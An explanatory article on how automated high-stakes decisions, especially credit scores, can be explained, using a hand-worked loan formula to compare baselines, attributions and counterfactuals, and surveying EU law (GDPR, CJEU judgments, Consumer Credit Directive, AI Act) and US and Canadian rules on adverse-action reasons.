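# Explaining high-stakes AI decisions: what must be shown, and how to measure and chart the influence of each input

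## What an explanation of an automated decision has to do

Automated decision-making is the use of software to reach a decision about a person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, uses the term only for decisions that a computer makes without human input. Its *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking* gives refusals of loans and jobs as examples. Many systems instead produce a score or recommendation that an official, a doctor or a manager considers when making the decision.

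Older programs for automated decisions followed rules that people had written. Many newer ones come from machine learning, in which a training procedure sets the program's internal numbers from past cases, so there may be no written reason for a particular decision. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to recover such reasons afterwards or to build models that people can follow from the start. How good an explanation is depends on who wants it and what they plan to use it for.

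### Which decisions are high-stakes

A decision is usually considered high-stakes if a mistake would do serious harm. A questionnaire in *Position* (2026), a paper on matching AI systems to human reasoning, calls a situation high-stakes if an error would "dramatically affect people's lives or wellbeing", and its running example is kidney allocation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where errors do little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative may be unacceptable.

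The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats a decision as significant if it changes someone's legal position or has a similarly serious effect. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, includes the automatic refusal of an online credit application, a benefit award, a hiring filter and, depending on the circumstances, a frozen bank account. A video service's recommendations usually do not count as significant. A decision that is trivial for one person can be serious for another, such as a child, and the ICO tells organisations that cannot reliably separate the two groups to protect everyone.

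The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses 65 risk questions to place federal systems on one of four levels, instead of setting a single threshold. The questions cover rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. The level reflects more than harm to the person, because questions about impact supply at most 52 of the 169 risk points, while questions about data supply up to 55.

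### Who needs the explanation

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people with an interest in explanations into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. To work out what an explanation must contain, it is enough to consider four parties: the person affected, the official or clinician who acts on the output, the validator who checks the model, and the regulator or court. A deployer mainly needs to have the material ready to answer these four parties' questions.

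*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims that a person affected by a decision may have: to understand why it came out as it did, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result later. Contesting a decision means challenging it as wrong or unlawful in order to have it overturned. The steps that lead to a better decision later are called recourse. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts needs to see the debt figure to contest the decision, and advice about earning more would not help.

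Wachter and colleagues argue that none of the three aims requires an account of the model's inner logic. They propose the counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes to the facts would have produced a different decision. In their example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Counterfactuals seem strongest for recourse. They include only the facts that they change, so an applicant cannot learn from one whether the lender also used information it had no right to use.

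The official or clinician has to decide whether to follow the output in the case at hand, and a score alone gives them little basis for doing anything but approving it. Langer and colleagues point out that users may waste effort supervising a system they trust too little, or follow one they trust too much when they should object. Under the ICO draft, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to change the result, takes the relevant data into account, and understands the system's logic and limitations.

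A validator looks for patterns across many cases. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's fraud detector that reads 87 quantities about each card payment and processes about 4.2 million payments a day, of which roughly 0.08% are fraudulent. In testing, it caught 83% of frauds, and 71% of its alarms were correct. If those rates hold in use, it flags about 1,100 genuine payments every day. Each of those cardholders may want to know about one payment, but the bank's data scientists want to know whether the false alarms cluster in one type of shop or one region. They can't learn that from any single explanation.

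Regulators and courts must reconstruct what happened after the fact, often much later. The fraud detector therefore needs logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, from which an auditor can retrace an individual blocking decision. Regulators and courts must also be able to establish who is answerable when something went wrong.

One document will rarely serve all four. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality auditors need may conflict with the simplicity end-users want. Mestre and colleagues rated five families of explanation methods for compliance staff, users and developers, and no family rated best for all three groups, though the ratings were based on the literature rather than tests with people. There is even less evidence that explanations bring the benefits claimed for them. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that call explainability indispensable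 for some goal, most of them without empirical support. They also distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair; an explanation can provide that knowledge, but someone still has to fix an unfair system.

### A loan model small enough to work by hand

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 600:

score = 500 + 4 × income − 3 × debt share + 10 × history, less 40 if debt share is above 40 and history is under 3

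Income is in thousands of euros a year, debt share is the percentage of income spent on debts, and history is the number of years the applicant has had credit. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt share of 45 and a history of 2 years. The score is 500 + 120 − 135 + 20 − 40 = 465, and the lender refuses.

To make comparisons, we assume a population in which incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 70, debt shares from 10 to 50 and histories from 0 to 10 years, all independently of one another. A person in the middle of every range (income 45, debt share 30, history 5) scores 640. The average score is 637. This is because 25% of people have a debt share above 40 and 30% have a history under 3 years, so 7.5% have both and get the 40-point deduction, which lowers the average by 3 points.

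### Inputs, weights and other terms

The word "parameter" has two meanings. In ordinary speech, the parameters of a loan decision are the facts that go into it, such as income. Engineers use the word for the numbers inside the model that training sets. An *input* is a number given to the model about a case, such as 30, 45 or 2 for this applicant. A *weight* is a number inside the model, such as the 4 that multiplies income. Inputs differ from person to person, but the weights are the same for everyone until somebody retrains the model.

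Most legal duties to explain automated decisions concern the inputs. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), EU data protection law requires credit bureaus to set out which data influence a score and how. The Government of Canada requires explanations of its automated systems to cover the input data, the criteria for evaluating them and the principal factors behind a decision. A list of a model's weights would seldom satisfy anyone, since for a large neural network it would run to millions of numbers or more. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) observe that printing them all out is technically an explanation but practically useless.

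The loan formula is an *interpretable model* because it is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. A black box is a model that people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because it is a trade secret. Black boxes are usually explained with a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after training. Many of these methods work on any model, as the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* explains. They typically vary the inputs and observe the output, so the explanation may differ from what the model did. *Faithfulness* is how closely the two match. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and calls for interpretable models instead.

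A *local explanation* explains one decision, such as the score of 465. A *global explanation* explains the model's behaviour over a population, for example that each extra year of history adds 10 points and that the special deduction applies to 7.5% of people. An *attribution* is a number that measures how much one input, or one internal part of the model, contributed to an output. It is always measured against a *baseline*, which is a reference case or population. An *interaction* is an effect that occurs only when two or more inputs combine. The 40-point deduction is an interaction because it requires both a high debt share and a short credit history. It does not apply to someone with a debt share of 45 and five years of history, or to someone with a debt share of 35 and two years of history.

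Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations that only identify the attributes (their word for inputs) that went into a decision from those that show how the model used them, which by their definition includes something about where the decision would change. "We considered your income, your debts and your credit history" only identifies attributes. So does a ranking with income at the top, however precise its percentages, which is why the distinction matters a lot for charts and rankings. "Each point of debt share subtracts 3 points, and a short history subtracts another 40 if debt share is above 40" shows use. Sheh and Monteath treat how the model came out of its training data as a separate question. The loan formula doesn't answer that question, so the applicant can't learn from it why each point of debt share subtracts 3 points and not 2.

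### Why was the applicant refused?

Even with a formula this simple, the answer depends on the reference case. Each row below correctly shows how many points the applicant gains and loses against a different one.

| Reference case (income, debt share, history) | Its score | Income | Debt share | History | Joint deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero (0, 0, 0) | 500 | +120 | −135 | +20 | −40 |
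| Middle of the population (45, 30, 5) | 640 | −60 | −45 | −30 | −40 |
| Best in the population (70, 10, 10) | 850 | −160 | −105 | −80 | −40 |

Someone who reads the formula directly is using the top row, probably without noticing. In that row, only debt counts against the applicant, and the income of 30 adds 120 points. But the row compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, and nobody in the population does. Compared with the middle applicant, the same income takes away 60 points.

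In that middle row, income is the largest single loss if the joint deduction has its own column. A lender that has to name individual inputs must assign those 40 points to debt share, history or both. It could assign them all to debt share, since a debt share of 40 would have avoided them, and debt would then be the largest loss at 85. It could also assign them all to history, since one more year would have avoided them, which would make history the largest at 70. Splitting them evenly gives debt 65, income 60 and history 50. Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, are one principled way to divide such an amount, but the lender still has to choose the baseline. If the baseline is the best applicant, income is the largest loss however the lender divides the 40 points.

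Counterfactuals lead to different answers again. With everything else unchanged, the lender would have approved the same applicant with either an income of €63,750 or a debt share of 13.3% or less. Wachter and colleagues accept that one decision can have several true counterfactuals, and suggest choosing among them by what the person could realistically change. Removing the joint deduction would not have led to approval, because the score would still have been 505.

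Sheh and Monteath write that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision and that only one truly matches the process behind it. In the loan case that process is known completely, yet it is still hard to decide what to explain. The arithmetic shows how the model reached 465, but "Why was I refused?" also implies a comparison, either with applicants who were accepted or with what would have been enough. The right comparison depends on the purpose of the explanation. An applicant who plans to apply again next year has most use for the counterfactuals. A validator might care more that, for anyone with a short history, moving from a debt share of 40 to 41 lowers the score by 43 points, while the previous step lowers it by 3.

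SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, has been trying something close to this. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score that replaced some 250 data points with twelve criteria, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. Each criterion earns points, and anyone can add them up. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. The published tables show how an input is used. For the age of the oldest bank contract, SCHUFA gives 0 points in the first three months, 12 after a year, 49 after ten years and 69 after twenty. A person with no bank contract gets 18, so someone who opens a first account with an overdraft loses 18 points on this criterion and is still 6 points down after a year.

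People still complained that they could not tell why their score had dropped. Between March and May 2026, vzbv collected cases from consumer advice centres, including a man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts whose score was 695. The federation picked striking cases, so they do not show how common the problem is. The problem seems to be the baseline, because these people were comparing the new score with their old rating, and a table of points for the new formula cannot explain a drop from a rating produced by a different one. They also could not be sure that companies were using the new score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reported that only around a quarter of the companies that had used the bureau's older industry scores had switched to it, with about half expected to have done so by the end of 2026.

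## What European law requires a decision-maker to show

A lender in the EU that refuses the applicant who scored 465 needs to check three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone. The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments in which automated processing plays any part. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems classed as high-risk, though the EU has postponed most of these duties.

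Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a purely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

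Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone subject to such a decision ask the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, not in any of these articles. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since largely settled who must provide the information and what it must contain.

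### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, arose after a lender refused a woman a loan on receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weighting as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

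If that last argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score to her. Article 15(1)(h) would not have applied to SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The lender would have made one, but lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores. The CJEU pointed to this gap in protection when it rejected the argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. It also relied on the referring German court's finding that, when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

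The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a bureau whose scores count as decisions can operate only under one of the exceptions. A German provision might supply one, but the referring court had serious doubts about it because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to that court, in Wiesbaden, to settle the point.

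The judgment sets no figure for how strongly a lender must draw on a score. If a bureau runs the loan formula from the previous section and a lender refuses nearly everyone who scores below 600, the bureau owes the applicant information about the score of 465. If the lender's staff read each file and often approve people below 600 or refuse people above it, the score probably doesn't have the determining role that the CJEU described. A lender that records how often its staff depart from the score will have evidence of whether the score has that role.

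### What the explanation has to contain

The SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much a person can learn under Article 15(1)(h), as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. Yet the information the agency gave her showed very good credit standing. The agency also told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered it to disclose more, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that it had infringed Article 15(1)(h). That decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing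 further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK went to court again, this time in Vienna, and the judges asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert said it should provide at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert said, the agency should also provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

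The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The controller must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Simply sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The controller must still give an explanation when the mechanism is complex.

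English versions of the judgment differ on what the person must be able to understand. The provisional text mentions only which of their data the controller used. The version in Open Casebook's *Case law* adds "in what way", and the court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also refers to how the controller used the data. This matters for charts and rankings because, on the fuller wording, a reply that only identifies the inputs, in Sheh and Monteath's sense, would not be enough.

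The CJEU suggested one form an explanation could take. In a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the CJEU doesn't use the term. It is only a suggestion to the Vienna court, and it doesn't quite fit the CJEU's aim of letting people contest decisions, because counterfactuals mainly serve recourse, which means showing people what to change to get a different result. The CJEU deals with wrong data separately, since the opening words of Article 15(1) already entitle people to the data held about them. Someone who wants to contest a refusal therefore has reason to ask for both the counterfactual and the data.

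A reply to the refused loan applicant could meet the judgment's requirements in a few sentences. It would give the three inputs, the points that each adds or subtracts, the joint deduction of 40, the approval mark of 600, and one or two changes that would have led to approval. It could probably include the whole formula too, since the CJEU objected to complex formulas provided on their own.

The words "actually applied" create a difficulty for black boxes. CK had received an account that did not fit the refusal, and the CJEU held that the agency would have to explain any difference between the result it told her and the actual profiling result. A post-hoc explanation with poor faithfulness seems open to the same objection, because it describes a different procedure from the one that produced the decision. The judgment does not discuss such methods, so it is unclear how much error a court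 would tolerate.

The Vienna court also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. The CJEU answered this for her personal data, which she can inspect, but did not say how she could test the explanation itself. In practice, an authority or a court may have to test it.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had cited trade secrecy to justify its refusal to explain, as SCHUFA had before it. After the 2025 judgment, a controller can still raise this defence but cannot decide whether it succeeds. If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person gets to see. That may be only part of the material, but under recital 63 the controller cannot withhold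 everything.

Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because the balancing must be done case by case and a member state cannot fix its result in advance. The expert's list of other people's scores would have to go through the same balancing.

This lets an independent body compare the explanation with the model, but it takes time because the person has to complain or sue first. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

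The law firm CMS argues that uncertainty about the procedure and the risk of inconsistent practice between countries weaken the protection of trade secrets and may discourage organisations from invoking it. It also reports that, on the day of the judgment, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint about a Swedish bank that had cited trade secrecy when it refused to disclose the logic behind a mortgage rate.

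### Credit decisions in which a person takes part

Suppose the lender's software only calculates the 465, and a loan officer studies the file and decides. If the officer's involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant can no longer count on the protection of Article 22.

For consumer credit, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, has a much lower threshold. Article 18(8) applies wherever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then ask the creditor for human intervention, which has three parts:

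- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
- an opportunity to put their own view to the creditor
- a review of the assessment and of the decision on the credit

The creditor must inform consumers of this right. If it rejects an application, Article 18(9) requires it to tell the consumer without delay. Where applicable, it must also say that the assessment is based on automated processing, that the consumer has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

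The creditor owes the explanation even if it bought the score from a bureau. Lenders generally lack the information to give one, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case, so a lender that buys scores would be wise to have its contract require the bureau to supply enough detail. The right to an explanation doesn't depend on a refusal, so someone who got a smaller loan than they wanted could also use it.

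When a person makes the decision, "effects on the decision" may be the hardest part to explain. An attribution can show that a debt share of 45 lowered the score by 45 points compared with the middle of the population. Only a record of the loan officer's reasoning can show whether the officer treated the score of 465 as final or hardly looked at it. Article 18 does not specify which "risks" the creditor must explain, although a known tendency to score people with short credit histories inaccurately would be an obvious candidate.

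An honest explanation can also reveal a breach, because Article 18 restricts the information creditors may use in the assessment. They must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health or religion, or rely on credit history alone. The loan model's three inputs appear to comply, but adding a fourth taken from an applicant's social media contacts would breach the article.

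According to its recitals, the directive applies to credit of up to €100,000 and extends to loans under €200 and "buy now, pay later" offers, while mortgages stay under a separate directive. Under the recitals, the GDPR also still applies, so a borrower who meets the conditions of both laws can use both.

A directive instructs member states to change their own laws, and as a rule a private lender owes duties only under those national laws. Austria has a new consumer credit act that implements the directive from 20 November 2026, according to the trade association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, from the German consumer advice organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, gives the same date for Germany. Spain was late, and on 2 October the news site Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026)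 reported that Brussels had given the country two months to adapt its rules. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported that implementation still varied between countries two days after the starting date. Where the national law is missing, a borrower may have to rely on the GDPR.

### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority. A bank that buys scoring software is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

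Under the same definitions, an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. If a lender's staff had chosen every number in the loan formula by hand, the formula would arguably not be an AI system, but it might well be one if its weights came from training on past loans. The distinction does not matter under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, which both refer to automated processing.

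Annex III of the act lists uses that count as high-risk, among them credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits. Three articles concern explanations of such systems:

- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any capability to provide information that helps to explain the output.
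- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse a result.
- Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. If a deployer makes a decision on the basis of an Annex III system's output, the person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

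Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act were all due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the application of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. That delay covers Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, concludes that a rejected job applicant already has the right because Article 86 has applied since 2 August. The legislature named the parts it was postponing and did not include Article 86, which supports this reading. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III, although it does not mention Article 86.

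A deployer could reply that the right in Article 86 exists but covers no system until December 2027. Article 86 applies only to decisions that rest on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The rule that makes those systems high-risk is Article 6, which is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply until that date. The argument's weak point is that Annex III, which lists recruitment systems, is outside Chapter III. But Article 6 also excludes some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, so the annex alone does not settle every case. Neither Mahale nor White & Case adopts this second reading. The first seems to fit the wording better, but a deployer that refused a request today would have an arguable case.

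The duties that would support the right do not yet apply, even if the right itself does, so a deployer may owe an explanation before its provider has any duty under Article 13 to supply the material for one. Mahale stresses that the amendment also postponed the duty to keep logs and technical documentation, which could provide evidence of whether an explanation is true. The amending regulation, as Mahale quotes it, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in appointing national authorities.

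The "role" of a system can also be ambiguous, as Mahale shows with a simulated chain of four steps. One step retrieves information, a later step acts on it, and the other two have no effect on the outcome. A rule for locating the point where the outcome became fixed picked the acting step in all 60 runs. A measure of how much difference each step's own choice made ranked the retrieval step highest in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, so a deployer would have to state which question it is answering. The example is small and artificial, but the same choice would arise for any system that reaches a decision in several steps.

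The dispute over Article 86 matters less for loans than for recruitment, education and benefits, where an official or manager may make the decision with the help of a score. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and borrowers can rely on the GDPR and, where national law is in place, Article 18(8).

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it in the same package as the AI Act changes, and the EU then split off the AI part to pass it in time. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the rest, including the GDPR amendments, when White & Case reported in the summer of 2026.

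| Duty | Trigger | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The controller, which may be the credit bureau | The person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied; under the contract and consent exceptions, also human intervention and a chance to contest | Already applies |
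| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), protected information | The controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data | The controller | The data protection authority or court | The protected material, for balancing | Already applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The creditor | The consumer, on request | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
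| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) | A rejected credit application | The creditor | The consumer, without a request | Prompt notice and, where applicable, the use of automated processing, the right to human assessment and the way to contest | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | The provider | The deployer | Instructions and a system whose output the deployer can interpret | 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
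| AI Act, Article 14 | Design of a high-risk system | The provider | The people who oversee it | The means to understand, disregard and reverse its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of an Annex III system, which the person considers harmful | The deployer | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, or in effect 2 December 2027 on the second reading |

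## What the law requires in the United States and Canada

In the United States and Canada, separate rules cover credit, medical software and banks' internal checks, and they require different kinds of information for different people. Neither country has a national law that gives people a general right, like the one the CJEU found in the GDPR, to an explanation of automated decisions.

| What someone must be able to see | Rule | Who sees it |
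|---|---|---|
| The principal reasons for refusing credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The applicant |
| The outside source of the data, and the key factors behind a credit score | Fair Credit Reporting Act | The applicant |
| The role AI played in an important decision | Colorado's amended AI law, from 1 January 2027 | The person affected |
| Evidence that a model works as intended | SR 26-2 in the US (not enforceable) and Guideline E-23 in Canada, from 2027 | The bank's reviewers and its supervisor |
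| The basis of a medical recommendation | The exemption of some clinical software from device regulation | The clinician |

### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. It is implemented by Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under section 1002.9, a lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as a reason, so telling the applicant in our example "you scored 465 and needed 600" would not be enough.

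This duty applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, links the reasons to the stage at which the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage but a loan officer refused them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell between a clear pass and a clear fail and an officer then refused, the reasons must come from both. A US lender therefore needs a record of which stage produced the refusal, but it doesn't face the European question of whether the decision was solely automated.

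The commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

However, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The CFPB gives the example of a notice that lists "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Our lender could apparently comply by writing "income, debt share, length of credit history". In Sheh and Monteath's terms, such a notice identifies the attributes without showing how the model used them, and it would probably fall short of what the CJEU requires. A lender must also disclose a factor such as the age of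 a car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but the applicant won't learn from the notice whether it made sense to use that factor.

### Two ways to choose the reasons

A lender that uses a scoring system has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, which can be the average for all applicants or for only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

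The loan model shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the population defined earlier is everyone who applies. The table compares the applicant's points with the two averages, rounded to whole points. The pass-mark group is people who score exactly 600.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average at the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 180 | 60 | 152 | 32 |
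| Debt share | −135 | −90 | 45 | −95 | 40 |
| Credit history | 20 | 50 | 30 | 46 | 26 |
| Joint deduction | −40 | −3 | 37 | −3 | 37 |
| Total score, with the starting 500 | 465 | 637 | 172 | 600 | 135 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income when compared with all applicants, but in debt share when compared with people at the pass mark. Points for income vary by up to 200 across the population, more than for any other factor, so people who only just pass tend to have low incomes. They earn about €37,900 on average, compared with €45,000 for all applicants, so an income of €30,000 is less unusual among them.

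The commentary doesn't explain how to divide the joint deduction between debt share and history. If the lender splits it evenly, the reasons rank as debt share, income, history when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and as debt share, history, income when the applicant is compared with people at the pass mark. A lender that gave only two reasons would therefore mention income under the first method but not the second.

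The lender can avoid the problem by listing all three inputs. A lender with dozens of inputs can't list them all if it follows the advice to stop at about four, so the comparison group may determine whether an applicant hears about a factor. People at the pass mark seem the better group for someone who wants to know why they missed approval, since the shortfalls add up to the 135 missing points. The average of all applicants is easier to calculate and doesn't change when the lender moves the pass mark.

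Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar to either". This requirement seems to rule out the all-zero baseline, which counts the applicant's income in their favour when both official methods count it against them.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. A neural network has no such points, so the lender first has to calculate them with an attribution method. FinRegLab, a US research organisation that studies financial technology, stresses in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) that lenders who use machine learning must still give specific and accurate principal reasons, and recommends that they validate the technique they use to produce those reasons.

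### Credit reports and key factors

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers information that comes from outside the lender. If a credit report contributed to a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant and, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes, identify the company that supplied it. The applicant can then get a copy from that company and dispute any errors. If the file contains another person's debts, this is probably more useful to the applicant than the list of reasons, because it shows where the error came from.

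A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries about the person was one of them. These factors explain the bureau's score, so they can differ from the principal reasons under Regulation B, which explain the lender's decision. If late payments had lowered the score our lender bought from a bureau, they would be a key factor, but income could still be a principal reason for the refusal.

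Under the CFPB commentary, a lender that refuses someone because of overdue debts must give the overdue debts as the reason. Telling the applicant that it used a credit report does not satisfy Regulation B, and neither does listing the key factors that hurt the applicant's credit score.

The FCRA's protection depends on how the lender obtained the data. In an example from PYMNTS, an applicant's rights differ depending on whether a rental history came from a reporting company or elsewhere. Two applicants refused for the same reason, missed rent, could therefore receive different notices.

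### What has changed since 2025

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars about these notices. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it did not reflect the actual one. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of documents on unrelated subjects, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

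Lenders lost a clear statement of the regulator's view, but their duty did not change. The circulars only interpreted the act and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons and make no exception for complex models. A lender cannot describe those reasons accurately if it cannot tell which factors its model used.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B with a final rule, in force since 21 July 2026, that removed liability for disparate impact. Such liability arises when a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the rule, writes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that a claim under the regulation now requires proof that the lender intended to treat people differently. The NCLC lists the notices under section 1002.9 among the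 parts that the rule left untouched. In August 2026 the commentary still contained the requirements and both methods described above.

The change matters for explanations because a model can disadvantage a group through an input that seems harmless. The Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies in this way, PYMNTS reported in November 2026. Under the new commentary, which the NCLC quotes, a proxy breaches the act only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A notice that lists "length of employment" would read the same whether or not that input disadvantaged a group. Finding out requires comparing results across groups, which an individual applicant can't do.

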